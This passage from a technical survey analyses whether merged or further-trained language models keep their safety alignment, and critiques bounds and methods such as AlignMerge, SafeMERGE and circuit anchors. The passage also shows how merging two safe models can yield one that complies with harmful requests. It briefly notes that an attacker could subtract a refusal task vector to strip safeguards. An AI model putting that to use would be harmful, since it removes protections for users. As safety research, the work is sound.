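where $g_x$ is the gradient of the score at the base model, and the response is safe when $s \ge 0$. The safe weights form a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If two points lie on the same side, so does the whole line between them. For merging weights $w_k$ that are non-negative and add up to 1,

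$$s\Big(x;\,\sum_k w_k\theta_k\Big) = \sum_k w_k\, s(x;\theta_k) \ge 0$$

whenever every parent is safe on $x$. The $(a,b)$ example escapes this argument because its harm depends on the product $ab$, which is not linear in the weights.

The argument applies to all prompts at once, even though each has its own half-space. The merged model can be unsafe only on prompts where at least one parent is unsafe, so its unsafe rate is at most the sum of the parents' rates. This is the same guarantee as for a router that keeps the parents separate.

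Averaging two safe models can produce an unsafe one when safety depends on more than one score, even if every score is linear in the weights. Suppose a model can refuse with "Sorry" or with "I", or comply with "Sure", and greedy decoding picks whichever scores highest. One parent gives them scores of 3, −3 and 1, and the other gives −3, 3 and 1, so both refuse. Their average gives 0, 0 and 1, so it complies. The safe weights are the union of two half-spaces, one for each way of refusing, and the line segment between two points in that union can leave it.

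The guarantee also requires the merged model to be a weighted average of its parents, with no negative weights. If the base model is safe too, it can count as another parent, and the coefficients on the task vectors can then sum to anything from 0 to 1. In task arithmetic, the sum is often greater than 1. Suppose the base model's safety score is 1 and each of two parents lowers it to 0.4. Adding both task vectors with a coefficient of 0.5 gives 0.4, but a coefficient of 1 gives $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$, which is unsafe. Yang and colleagues got their best results on eight image tasks with a coefficient of 0.3 for each task, which sums to 2.4. Negative coefficients also break the guarantee, because subtracting the task vector of a parent that raised the score lowers the score.

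Merging methods that don't treat all weights alike can produce models outside the range that averaging can reach, even with modest coefficients. For example, a model with two weights, $(a,b)$, might have a base at $(0,0)$ and a safety score of $1.5 - a - b$. The parents $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$ both score 0.5, and so does their average. TIES keeps the larger change in each position and returns $(2,2)$, which scores −2.5. Layer-wise merging coefficients could produce the same point by taking $a$ from one parent and $b$ from the other.

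### How far fine-tuned networks are from linear

The half-space argument also works for networks that are only approximately linear. Suppose the true score differs from its linear approximation by at most $\epsilon$ at each parent and at the merge. The merge is safe on a prompt if every parent's score is at least $2\epsilon$, since the approximation can understate the parents' scores by $\epsilon$ and overstate the merge's by $\epsilon$. The approximation error includes the second-order interference between task vectors.

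Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the error is large for CLIP. They applied task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to a *linearised* network, which is the first-order approximation of the real network at the base model. They also fine-tuned the linearised network directly. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after adding eight task vectors, with the coefficient tuned separately for each method.

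| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary task vectors, ordinary network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary task vectors, linearised network | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Task vectors from linearised fine-tuning, linearised network | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

If ordinary fine-tuning were close to linear, the second and third rows would nearly match. They differ by 10 to 14 points.

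A developer can make the assumption true by fine-tuning and shipping the linearised network, as in the last row. That model is exactly linear in its weights, and on these tasks it also merged better. Running it takes more compute, by a constant factor, because every prediction also needs a gradient calculation. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) likewise reports that linearised fine-tuning greatly reduces the disentanglement error on ViT-B/16. Both results are for image classifiers. A chat model's refusal involves many tokens and many possible wordings, so its safety would not reduce to one linear score even if its token scores were linear.

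Another approach keeps an ordinary language model near the linear regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards the base model during fine-tuning, and bounds the gap between the resulting network and its linearised counterpart. The bound depends on the same unmeasured constants as the weight-distance bounds, namely how quickly the network's outputs and gradients can change near the base model. It also grows with training time and covers outputs on the training inputs, under a squared loss. The bound would stay above zero even with an infinitely strong penalty, which would hold both models at the base and make the true gap zero.

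Linearity is also not enough for the task arithmetic property. In a linear network, adding task vector $\tau_j$ leaves the output on $x$ unchanged only if

$$\tau_j \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) = 0 .$$

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds if the base model uses entirely separate internal features for each task. The paper adds that such separation is rare in practice because tasks share features. For a harmful chemistry request, the shared features would include whatever the model uses to understand chemistry. The condition concerns the angle between a task vector and the gradient on each prompt, so it doesn't follow from the task vectors being at right angles to each other.

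### A theorem for one-layer transformers

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang et al., ICLR 2025) avoids the linear approximation. It analyses a transformer with one single-head attention layer and a small two-layer network on top, trained by stochastic gradient descent.

The tasks are simple enough to make this possible. Every input is a list of tokens, and the model has to give it one of two labels. Each task has a pattern $\mu$, a vector of length 1. Some tokens equal $\mu$, some equal $-\mu$, and the rest are irrelevant. The label is positive if $\mu$ outnumbers $-\mu$ and negative if it is the other way round. For two tasks, the correlation

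$$\alpha = \mu_1 \cdot \mu_2$$

is positive if the tasks are *aligned*, zero if they are *irrelevant* to each other and negative if they are *contradictory*.

The merge adds the first task vector with coefficient 1 and the second with coefficient $\lambda$. The table shows the values of $\lambda$ for which Li and colleagues prove that the merged model does well on both tasks, or does well on the first but fails the second. Here $\beta$ is a small positive number and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

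| Tasks | Good at both | Good at the first, bad at the second |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, $\alpha > 0$ | $\lambda \ge 1 - \alpha + \beta$ | $0 \le \lambda \le c/2$, if $\alpha < 1 - c$ |
| Irrelevant, $\alpha = 0$ | $\lambda \ge 1 + \beta$ | $\lambda \le 0$ |
| Contradictory, $\alpha < 0$ | none | negative, down to about $-1/\alpha^2$ |

"Good" means an average loss of at most a constant times a target $\epsilon$. On the first task, the bound also includes $|\lambda|\beta$, so it becomes too loose to be useful when the coefficient is very large in either direction. For contradictory tasks, the paper states the upper end of the range differently in the theorem, the remark after it and the summary, though all three versions are meant to describe a negative coefficient of limited size.

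These ranges hardly overlap with those of the half-space argument. For two irrelevant tasks, the theorem requires coefficients that add up to at least 2, while averaging requires a total of at most 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for simple averaging, which uses a coefficient of 0.5 for each task.

The theorem gives no number for a chat model because it leaves several constants unspecified. It also requires a very wide network. If the hidden constant were 1, a model with 4,096 irrelevant patterns would need about 140 million neurons in its upper layer, whereas chat models with 4,096-dimensional tokens typically have 10,000 to 15,000 neurons per layer. The data model also fits refusals poorly, because one phrase can make a long request harmful no matter how many reassuring phrases surround it.

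The qualitative predictions matched experiments better. Li and colleagues trained vision models to tell odd digits from even ones and coloured the digits to make pairs of tasks aligned, irrelevant or contradictory. They tried coefficients from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the first and second task at the best coefficient for each goal.

| Tasks | Best $\lambda$ to keep both | Accuracy | Best $\lambda$ to remove the second | Accuracy |
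|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6 and 92.5 | 0 | 95.2 and 90.5 |
| Irrelevant | 1.4 | 91.8 and 88.4 | −0.6 | 95.0 and 50.3 |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5 and 62.5 | −1.0 | 94.2 and 5.0 |

As predicted, no coefficient preserved both contradictory tasks, and none removed one of two aligned tasks while keeping the other. If one parent is safety-aligned and trained to refuse, and the other is trained to comply with every request, their tasks are almost completely contradictory.

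Another theorem covers a new task whose pattern partly overlaps with the parents' patterns, which must be orthogonal to one another. If $\gamma_i$ is the new task's correlation with parent $i$, the merged model does well when $\sum\lambda_i\gamma_i$ and $\sum\lambda_i\gamma_i^2$ both exceed 1 by some margin and no coefficient is too large. One could hope to apply this to new jailbreaks that resemble the ones a parent learned to refuse, but with a single parent and a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient would have to be above 4. In the digit experiment, the best merge reached 91.7% on the new task, compared with 88.1% for the better parent. But its $\sum\lambda_i\gamma_i^2$ was only about 0.51, and Li and colleagues had to lower the required value from just over 1 to 0.22 to make the theorem's region of coefficients match the results.

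They also prove that the guarantees still hold if the developer deletes the rows of a task vector that changed least. This gives some support to the trimming step in TIES. Their extension of the claim to DARE is less convincing because DARE drops entries at random, regardless of size.

### What the negation result means for unwanted behaviour

A developer could try to make a model safer by fine-tuning a copy to behave badly, computing the task vector and subtracting it from the original. In Li and colleagues' terms, the first task is the skill to keep and the second is the behaviour to remove.

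Their theorem's guarantee on unlearning is weaker than the term suggests. For irrelevant tasks, the condition $\lambda \le 0$ includes $\lambda = 0$, which means never adding the second task vector. Because the analysis starts from random weights, the merged model then fails the second task because it never learned it. The theorem doesn't cover the usual case in which a developer wants to remove a behaviour that the base model already has.

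Li and colleagues tested it on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the model on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted the task vector for the first Harry Potter book. With a coefficient of −1, the overlap between the model's output and that book fell by 37%. It fell by 35% for the second Harry Potter book, whose estimated correlation with the first was 0.50, and by 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*, whose correlation was 0.24. Most of the measured overlap with the target book remained, and overlap with the other books fell roughly in line with their similarity to it.

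Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove by subtraction when it is closely aligned with a useful skill, as knowing how to make a toxin is with answering ordinary chemistry questions. The theorem provides no negative coefficient for aligned tasks, and the Harry Potter result suggests that subtracting enough to remove the knowledge would damage the skill. Subtraction is more likely to work on behaviour unrelated to the skill, such as a habit of insulting users. But the same reasoning suggests that an attacker who subtracts a refusal task vector may keep any skill unrelated to refusing.

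A high loss on the unwanted task also doesn't show what the model does instead. After the subtraction, the merged model's accuracy on the unwanted task was at chance when the digit tasks were irrelevant to each other. When they were contradictory, its accuracy was only 5%, which means it had learned the unwanted task in reverse.

### Combining outputs instead of weights

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing how a change in weights affects the output. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, a paper from May 2026, avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone and combining the models' next-token probabilities. With a base model $p_b$ and parents $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the composed model is

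$$\hat p(v \mid h) \;\propto\; p_b(v \mid h)\; r_1(v \mid h) \cdots r_k(v \mid h), \qquad r_i = \frac{p_i}{p_b},$$

where $v$ is a possible next token and $h$ is the prompt plus the text generated so far. In terms of logits (the scores behind the probabilities), this adds each parent's change to the base model's scores, just as task arithmetic adds changes in weights. For models linear in their weights, the two methods give the same result.

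Kumar and colleagues prove that the composition is correct if at most one parent differs from the base model at each step. The other parents' ratios then equal 1, leaving the probabilities of the parent that differs. Their example is a trigonometry proof in which one parent applies an identity, another parent later applies a different one, and the base model does the algebra in between. A second version of the theorem allows this condition to hold in some transformed representation of the text instead of token by token.

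If the aligned parent is the base model, the result resembles the zero-degradation corollary: wherever no other parent changes the probabilities, the composed model responds exactly as the aligned parent would. It has the same weakness, because the assumption can fail at the step that decides whether the model refuses. When someone asks for ransomware, a safety parent raises the probability of a refusal at the first word, and a coding parent may raise the probability of starting the program there.

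Composing two models that usually refuse can also produce one that usually complies. Suppose the first word of a response marks it as either a refusal or compliance. The base model refuses 88% of the time (a logit difference of 2), and each of two parents refuses 62% of the time (a difference of 0.5). The composed difference is $0.5 + 0.5 - 2 = -1$, so the composed model refuses only 27% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to task vectors with coefficients outside the averaging range.

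A developer can at least see this happening, because all the probabilities are available at every step. The developer can also use them to limit the coding parent's influence, which gives a stronger guarantee. If the ratio $p_{\text{code}}/p_b$ always stays within a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$ of 1, composition can make a response of $L$ tokens at most $e^{2\epsilon L}$ times as probable as it was under the safety parent. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 300 tokens, an unsafe rate of 1% could rise to at most 1.8%. The developer can enforce the limit by clipping the ratio, and the bound doesn't depend on any property of the weights. But clipping this tightly would leave the coding parent with almost no effect on harmless requests either.

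In practice, the separation between skills holds only partly. Kumar and colleagues composed Gemma 2 2B with a mathematics parent and a coding parent. The composed model scored 30.5% on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, up from 24.4% for the coding parent. It scored 41.2% on GSM8K, down from 50.2% for the mathematics parent. With more than two parents, the output deteriorated sharply, and the model often produced gibberish after finishing an answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the parents differed on when to stop. They did not test refusals or make strong comparisons with weight merging.

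The composed model also lacks the main advantage of merging, because using two parents and a base model requires three sets of weights in memory, three caches of intermediate results and three model evaluations for every token.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far weight merging departs from this formula. They computed the distance between a merged model's next-token probabilities and the ones that logit composition predicts, then divided it by the merged model's distance from the base model. The ratio should be zero if the network is linear in its weights or has the task arithmetic property.

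On code prompts, the ratio for a code and safety merge of Qwen2.5-1.5B was 6.0 percentage points higher than for a code and mathematics merge, so the ratio for the code and safety merge was at least 6%. The difference was 9.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter version, so these results give no sign that larger models come closer to the ideal. On mathematics prompts, the smaller model showed almost no difference.

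Prompt format mattered as much as content. On one set of public code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts in the fine-tuning template, and rose to 12.5 in a chat template that the parent models had not seen in training. The researchers attribute the fall to the denominator of the ratio, not to weaker interference. A developer who runs held-out safety tests only in the training template could miss interference that appears when users' software formats requests differently.

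*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes another way of combining outputs, which doesn't require the models to have separate skills. Its algorithm takes several models' output distributions and either returns a response or abstains. Its risk is provably competitive with that of the safest models, even if the developer doesn't know which ones those are. However, it must sometimes abstain, and the safe models must overlap, meaning that they give reasonable probability to the same responses. Developers merge specialists because one can give answers that the others can't, so the overlap may be smallest on the questions for which they wanted the merge.

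## Merging methods with a built-in safety constraint

Combining models' outputs requires keeping every parent model in memory. Some recent methods instead produce a single merged network and build a safety constraint into the merging procedure. The constraint would be a certificate only if the merged network provably satisfied it and satisfying it provably limited unsafe responses. None of the methods below meets both conditions.

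### SafeMERGE's layer-by-layer test

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) repairs a chat model that lost some of its safety during fine-tuning. It merges only the layers that fail a test with the corresponding layers of a second model, fine-tuned on safe replies to harmful prompts.

For each layer, let $V$ be the chat model's weights minus those of the unaligned model it came from, which represents what alignment training changed. Let $\Delta W$ be the later fine-tuning update. The method projects the update onto the directions in $V$ and measures how much its direction changes:

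$$\rho = \cos\big(\Delta W,\; VV^\top \Delta W\big).$$

If $\rho$ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the layer gets a weighted average of the fine-tuning update and the safety model's update. The other layers keep the fine-tuning update unchanged.

The team tested four chat models, each fine-tuned on school mathematics and, separately, on medical questions. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics raised its share of harmful responses on the DirectHarm benchmark from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE cut that share to 8.8% and kept the gain in mathematics. Six of the eight repaired models were less harmful on DirectHarm than their original chat models, but the two versions of Llama-2 were 2.5 and 3.1 percentage points worse. These results may somewhat overstate the safety benefit, because the team also used DirectHarm to search for a good threshold on Qwen-2.

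The cosine test cannot bound alignment degradation, because it ignores the length of the update, which a weight-distance bound needs. An update that passes would still pass if it were 100 times as long, although the longer update could change the model's behaviour far more. Djuhera and colleagues chose the cosine because it ignores length, since a large update may be harmless. It also worked better in practice. When they used Euclidean distance instead, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1%, and its rate of harmful responses fell only to 17.4%.

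### How AlignMerge constrains a merge

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, take length into account. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an instruction-tuned base model. The parents are one or two specialists and a safety-tuned version of the base model, called the *safety anchor*, which is the aligned parent here.

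Write $\delta$ for the merged model's displacement from the base model and $\tau_k$ for the parents' task vectors. AlignMerge looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \|\delta - \tau_k\|_G^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\|P_A\,\delta\|_{F_A}^2 \;+\; \beta\,\big[\max(0,\; A_{\min} - A(\theta_0 + \delta))\big]^2 .$$

The sum over parents penalises the merged model's distance from each parent. Distance is defined by $G$, the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a parameter change in each direction. On its own, this term is smallest at the weighted average of the task vectors, whatever $G$ is. Without the two safety terms, AlignMerge would therefore be ordinary weighted averaging, with larger weights for parents with better alignment scores.

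The term with $\alpha$ penalises movement that is likely to affect safety. It uses a second Fisher matrix, $F_A$, computed on safety prompts and responses. The directions to which these responses are most sensitive form the *alignment subspace*, and $P_A$ keeps only the part of $\delta$ that lies in it. Roy and colleagues suggest keeping enough directions to cover 80% to 90% of the total sensitivity. The term does not penalise movement in the remaining directions.

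Suppose a model has two weights and only the first affects refusals. The average task vector is $(1, 1)$, $G$ treats both weights equally, and $F_A$ charges 4 for the first weight and nothing for the second. The second weight then moves the full distance of 1, while the first minimises $(\delta_1 - 1)^2 + 4\alpha\,\delta_1^2$, which gives

$$\delta_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 4\alpha}.$$

The first weight moves by 0.2 if $\alpha = 1$ and by 0.024 if $\alpha = 10$. A stronger penalty reduces the movement but never to zero.

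The term with $\beta$ is a *soft budget* on $A$, the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which Borah and colleagues introduced in 2025. To compute it, a developer runs the model on texts labelled safe or unsafe and records its internal activations. The index is high when the activations for safe texts form one tight cluster and those for unsafe texts form another, far away. Sampling settings such as temperature don't affect the index, because it depends on activations, not on the tokens the model picks.

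The budget $A_{\min}$ is a chosen share of the base model's index. In the paper's example, the base model scores 0.90 and the share is 95%, so the budget is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 incurs no penalty. One that scores 0.84 falls short by 0.015, so its penalty is $\beta \times 0.015^2 = 0.000225\beta$.

### Less toxicity on LLaMA-3

The table gives Roy and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3 8B. Toxicity rate and budget violations are percentages, and "movement" is the distance from the base model within the alignment subspace.

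| Model | Toxicity rate | AQI | Movement | Budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.4 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety anchor | 6.1 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Naive averaging | 22.7 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 27.6 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 9.8 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| AlignMerge without subspace penalty | 14.7 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 14.9 |
| AlignMerge without budget | 13.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 16.8 |

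Toxicity rose by 2.2 points relative to the safety anchor with AlignMerge and by 16.6 points with naive averaging. Both safety terms seem to matter, since removing either raised the toxicity rate to about 14%. The AlignMerge model also kept most of the specialists' skill, scoring 82.0 on instruction following, compared with 83.1 for the better specialist.

On the other four model families (Mistral, Qwen-2, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2), AlignMerge's toxicity rate was about 4 percentage points lower than the safety anchor's. The paper's summary overstates the gain over naive averaging. It lists a mean toxicity rate of 23.4% for naive averaging on these families, but the rates in the detailed tables average 16.9%. With the lower figure, AlignMerge's advantage is about 8 points instead of 14.5. None of the tables gives sample sizes or error margins.

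### Why the soft budget guarantees nothing

A hard constraint would leave no violations, but AlignMerge left 3.2%. Some shortfall is to be expected, because a squared penalty is almost zero close to the budget. Suppose that moving towards the parents lowers the first term by 3 for every unit of AQI lost. A shortfall of $v$ adds a penalty of $\beta v^2$, so the optimiser stops when the penalty rises as fast as the first term falls, which happens when $2\beta v = 3$. With $\beta = 100$, it stops 0.015 below the budget, at 0.84 in the paper's example. Raising $\beta$ to 1,000 cuts the shortfall to 0.0015 but doesn't remove it.

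A developer could enforce the budget strictly by rejecting any merge whose index falls below it, as Roy and colleagues recommend in a simplified version of their method. Whether AlignMerge passes would depend on where the developer sets the budget. Under the formal definition, the budget for LLaMA-3 is at most the base model's index of 0.62, well below AlignMerge's 0.77. Elsewhere they advise setting it slightly above the safety anchor's index, which is 0.78 for LLaMA-3, and AlignMerge would then fail.

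It is also unclear what the violation percentages measure, because the main text describes them only as the fraction of violations. A finished merge has one AQI, which either meets the budget or doesn't, so a rate of 3.2% must refer to something else, such as repeated runs or batches of prompts. On Mistral, the safety anchor had a higher violation rate than naive averaging (19.2% versus 16.4%), although its AQI was higher and its toxicity lower. The fall from 27.6% to 3.2% on LLaMA-3 is therefore weak evidence about safety, and the toxicity rates are better.

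A different problem with the subspace penalty is that it measures movement from the base model instead of the safety anchor. An infinitely strong penalty would keep the merged model at the base model's position within the alignment subspace. On LLaMA-3, the base model's toxicity rate was 18.4%, three times the safety anchor's. The safety anchor had moved 0.18 within that subspace, so the penalty discourages some of the changes that made the anchor safer. To limit alignment degradation as defined here, a developer would have to centre the penalty on the aligned parent.

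### From a latent index to unsafe responses

Even a guaranteed minimum AQI would not limit the unsafe rate without a proof that connects the two. Two models that differ only in the output layer, which turns the final activations into token scores, have the same activations on the same labelled texts and therefore the same AQI. But if one model's output layer swaps the scores of "Sorry" and "Sure", that model begins to comply wherever the other begins to refuse. Any bound based on AQI alone would be the same for both models.

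In the experiments, a higher AQI usually went with lower toxicity, but not always. Merging LLaMA-3 with Fisher-based weights raised the AQI from the base model's 0.62 to 0.65, but the toxicity rate also rose, from 18.4% to 19.2%.

The KL divergence does have a proven link to behaviour. Let $\kappa$ be the average KL divergence between the aligned parent's distribution over whole responses and the merged model's, on prompts from $D$. *Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result, then gives

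$$|\Delta_D| \le \sqrt{\kappa/2},$$

so a divergence of 0.005 would limit the change in the unsafe rate to 5 percentage points. AlignMerge's subspace penalty is related to this quantity, because a Fisher matrix approximates the KL divergence when the displacement is small. But the penalty leaves out every direction outside the subspace, and the approximation has no stated error limit for displacements as large as a merge's. A developer who wanted to use Pinsker's inequality would have to bound the real divergence, and 0.005 is very little for a response of several hundred tokens.

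Roy and colleagues describe AlignMerge as a way to reduce one kind of failure, not as a full safety certificate. They acknowledge that a merge could exploit the directions their subspace leaves out, and that harms missing from the safety prompts may get no protection. They also note that a model that refused everything could score well on AQI, and that rare jailbreaks might barely affect the score. Their tests used mainly single-turn English prompts, without large-scale human testing or attacks adapted to each model. The paper's conclusion is less careful, since it describes alignment as a "hard geometric invariant" although the objective contains only penalties.

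Even so, the constraint may well produce a merge that is more likely to pass a test on held-out safety prompts, and that test could then certify the merge without relying on AQI or the Fisher approximation.

### A conditional theorem about safety circuits

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, go further and prove a bound on refusals, but for continued training rather than merging. They study methods in which a chat model improves its reasoning by training further on its own outputs. Over 500 training steps, refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75%.

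To prevent this, they hold a small part of the model's internal activity close to its original state. Auxiliary networks called *transcoders* translate a layer's activity into a long list of features, most of them inactive on any one prompt. The features that contribute most to refusals, 1.2% to 1.8% of the total, form the *safety circuit*. During training, an *anchor loss* penalises the KL divergence between the circuit's original and current activations.

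If the anchor loss is at most $\epsilon$, the theorem states that the average probability of refusing harmful prompts changes by at most

$$C\sqrt{\epsilon}, \qquad C = \frac{L_g\, B\, \sqrt{|S|}}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of features in the circuit and $B$ is the largest activation a feature can have. The Lipschitz constant $L_g$ limits how much the refusal probability can change per unit of change in the circuit. The paper gives no value for $L_g$, $B$, $C$ or the final anchor loss and reports the circuit's size only as a percentage, so the bound is uncomputed.

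With an anchor loss of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01 and each unit of $C$ allows a change of 1 percentage point. The bound would be useful at $C = 5$ but is vacuous once $C$ reaches 100, which isn't an extreme value. For a circuit of 5,000 features, $\sqrt{|S|}/\sqrt{2}$ is 50, so $C$ reaches 100 when $L_g B$ reaches 2.

The proof of Liu and colleagues' theorem depends on the circuit controlling refusals, although they say the theorem does not assume this and treat it as a separate, empirical matter. In the proof, they write the refusal probability as approximately a function of the circuit's features, then bound any change in refusals by the change in those features. If other parts of the model could also affect refusals, refusals could disappear even though the circuit was unchanged and the anchor loss was zero.

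Their own experiment suggests that other parts do matter. When they set the whole circuit to zero in a Llama model, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing an equally large random set of features had no systematic effect. The circuit is clearly important, but the model still refused about half of the requests without it.

This assumption provides most of the theorem's strength. If refusals depended only on the circuit, and in the same way before and after training, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change to $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ without $C$. At a loss of 0.0001, that is 0.7 percentage points.

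This shortcut requires $\epsilon$ to be the KL divergence between the circuit's activations before and after training, taken over the harmful prompts in question. The paper's loss is harder to interpret, because a KL divergence compares probability distributions and a feature's activation on one prompt is a single number. One of the paper's solutions is to treat that number as the centre of a bell curve with an assumed standard deviation $\sigma$, which makes the loss equal to the squared change divided by $2\sigma^2$. Assuming a $\sigma$ ten times larger would cut the loss by a factor of 100 without changing the model, so a reported loss of 0.0001 would mean little unless $\sigma$ were also reported.

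The method worked well in the team's experiments. After 500 steps, an anchored Gemma-2-9B refused 98.47% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts that were not used to find the circuit, compared with 69.85% without the anchor. The theorem gives no figure for the rate of unrefused requests, but about 8 out of 520 would give a binomial upper limit of 2.8%, provided the requests were a random sample and had not influenced the training settings.

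The proof does not depend on how the weights changed, so a developer could in principle compute the anchor loss between an aligned parent and a merged model. For this to work, the transcoders, which were trained on other weights, would also have to describe the merged model accurately. Even then, a small loss might be weak evidence about behaviour, because internal similarity predicted behaviour poorly in Choudhary and colleagues' merges.

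### TwistedMerge and a different kind of alignment

Gong and Xu (2026) present TwistedMerge as a certification method for merging, but "alignment" in their paper means matching the internal coordinates of one network to those of another. Suppose a developer matches model A to B, B to C, and C back to A. If the three matches are consistent, a unit followed around the loop returns to where it started. If it returns with its sign flipped, the cause may be a single correctable bad match or an obstruction that no correction of the permitted kind can remove. TwistedMerge certifies which of these holds for a set of comparisons fixed in advance. When its mathematical conditions fail or estimation error leaves the answer open, it abstains and falls back on an ordinary merge or one with corrected matches. On 120 collections of naturally trained models, the loop errors did not predict how much performance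 a merge would lose, and Gong and Xu certified no obstructions. Such a certificate would describe only how the coordinates fit together, and a merge with consistent coordinates could still comply with every harmful request.
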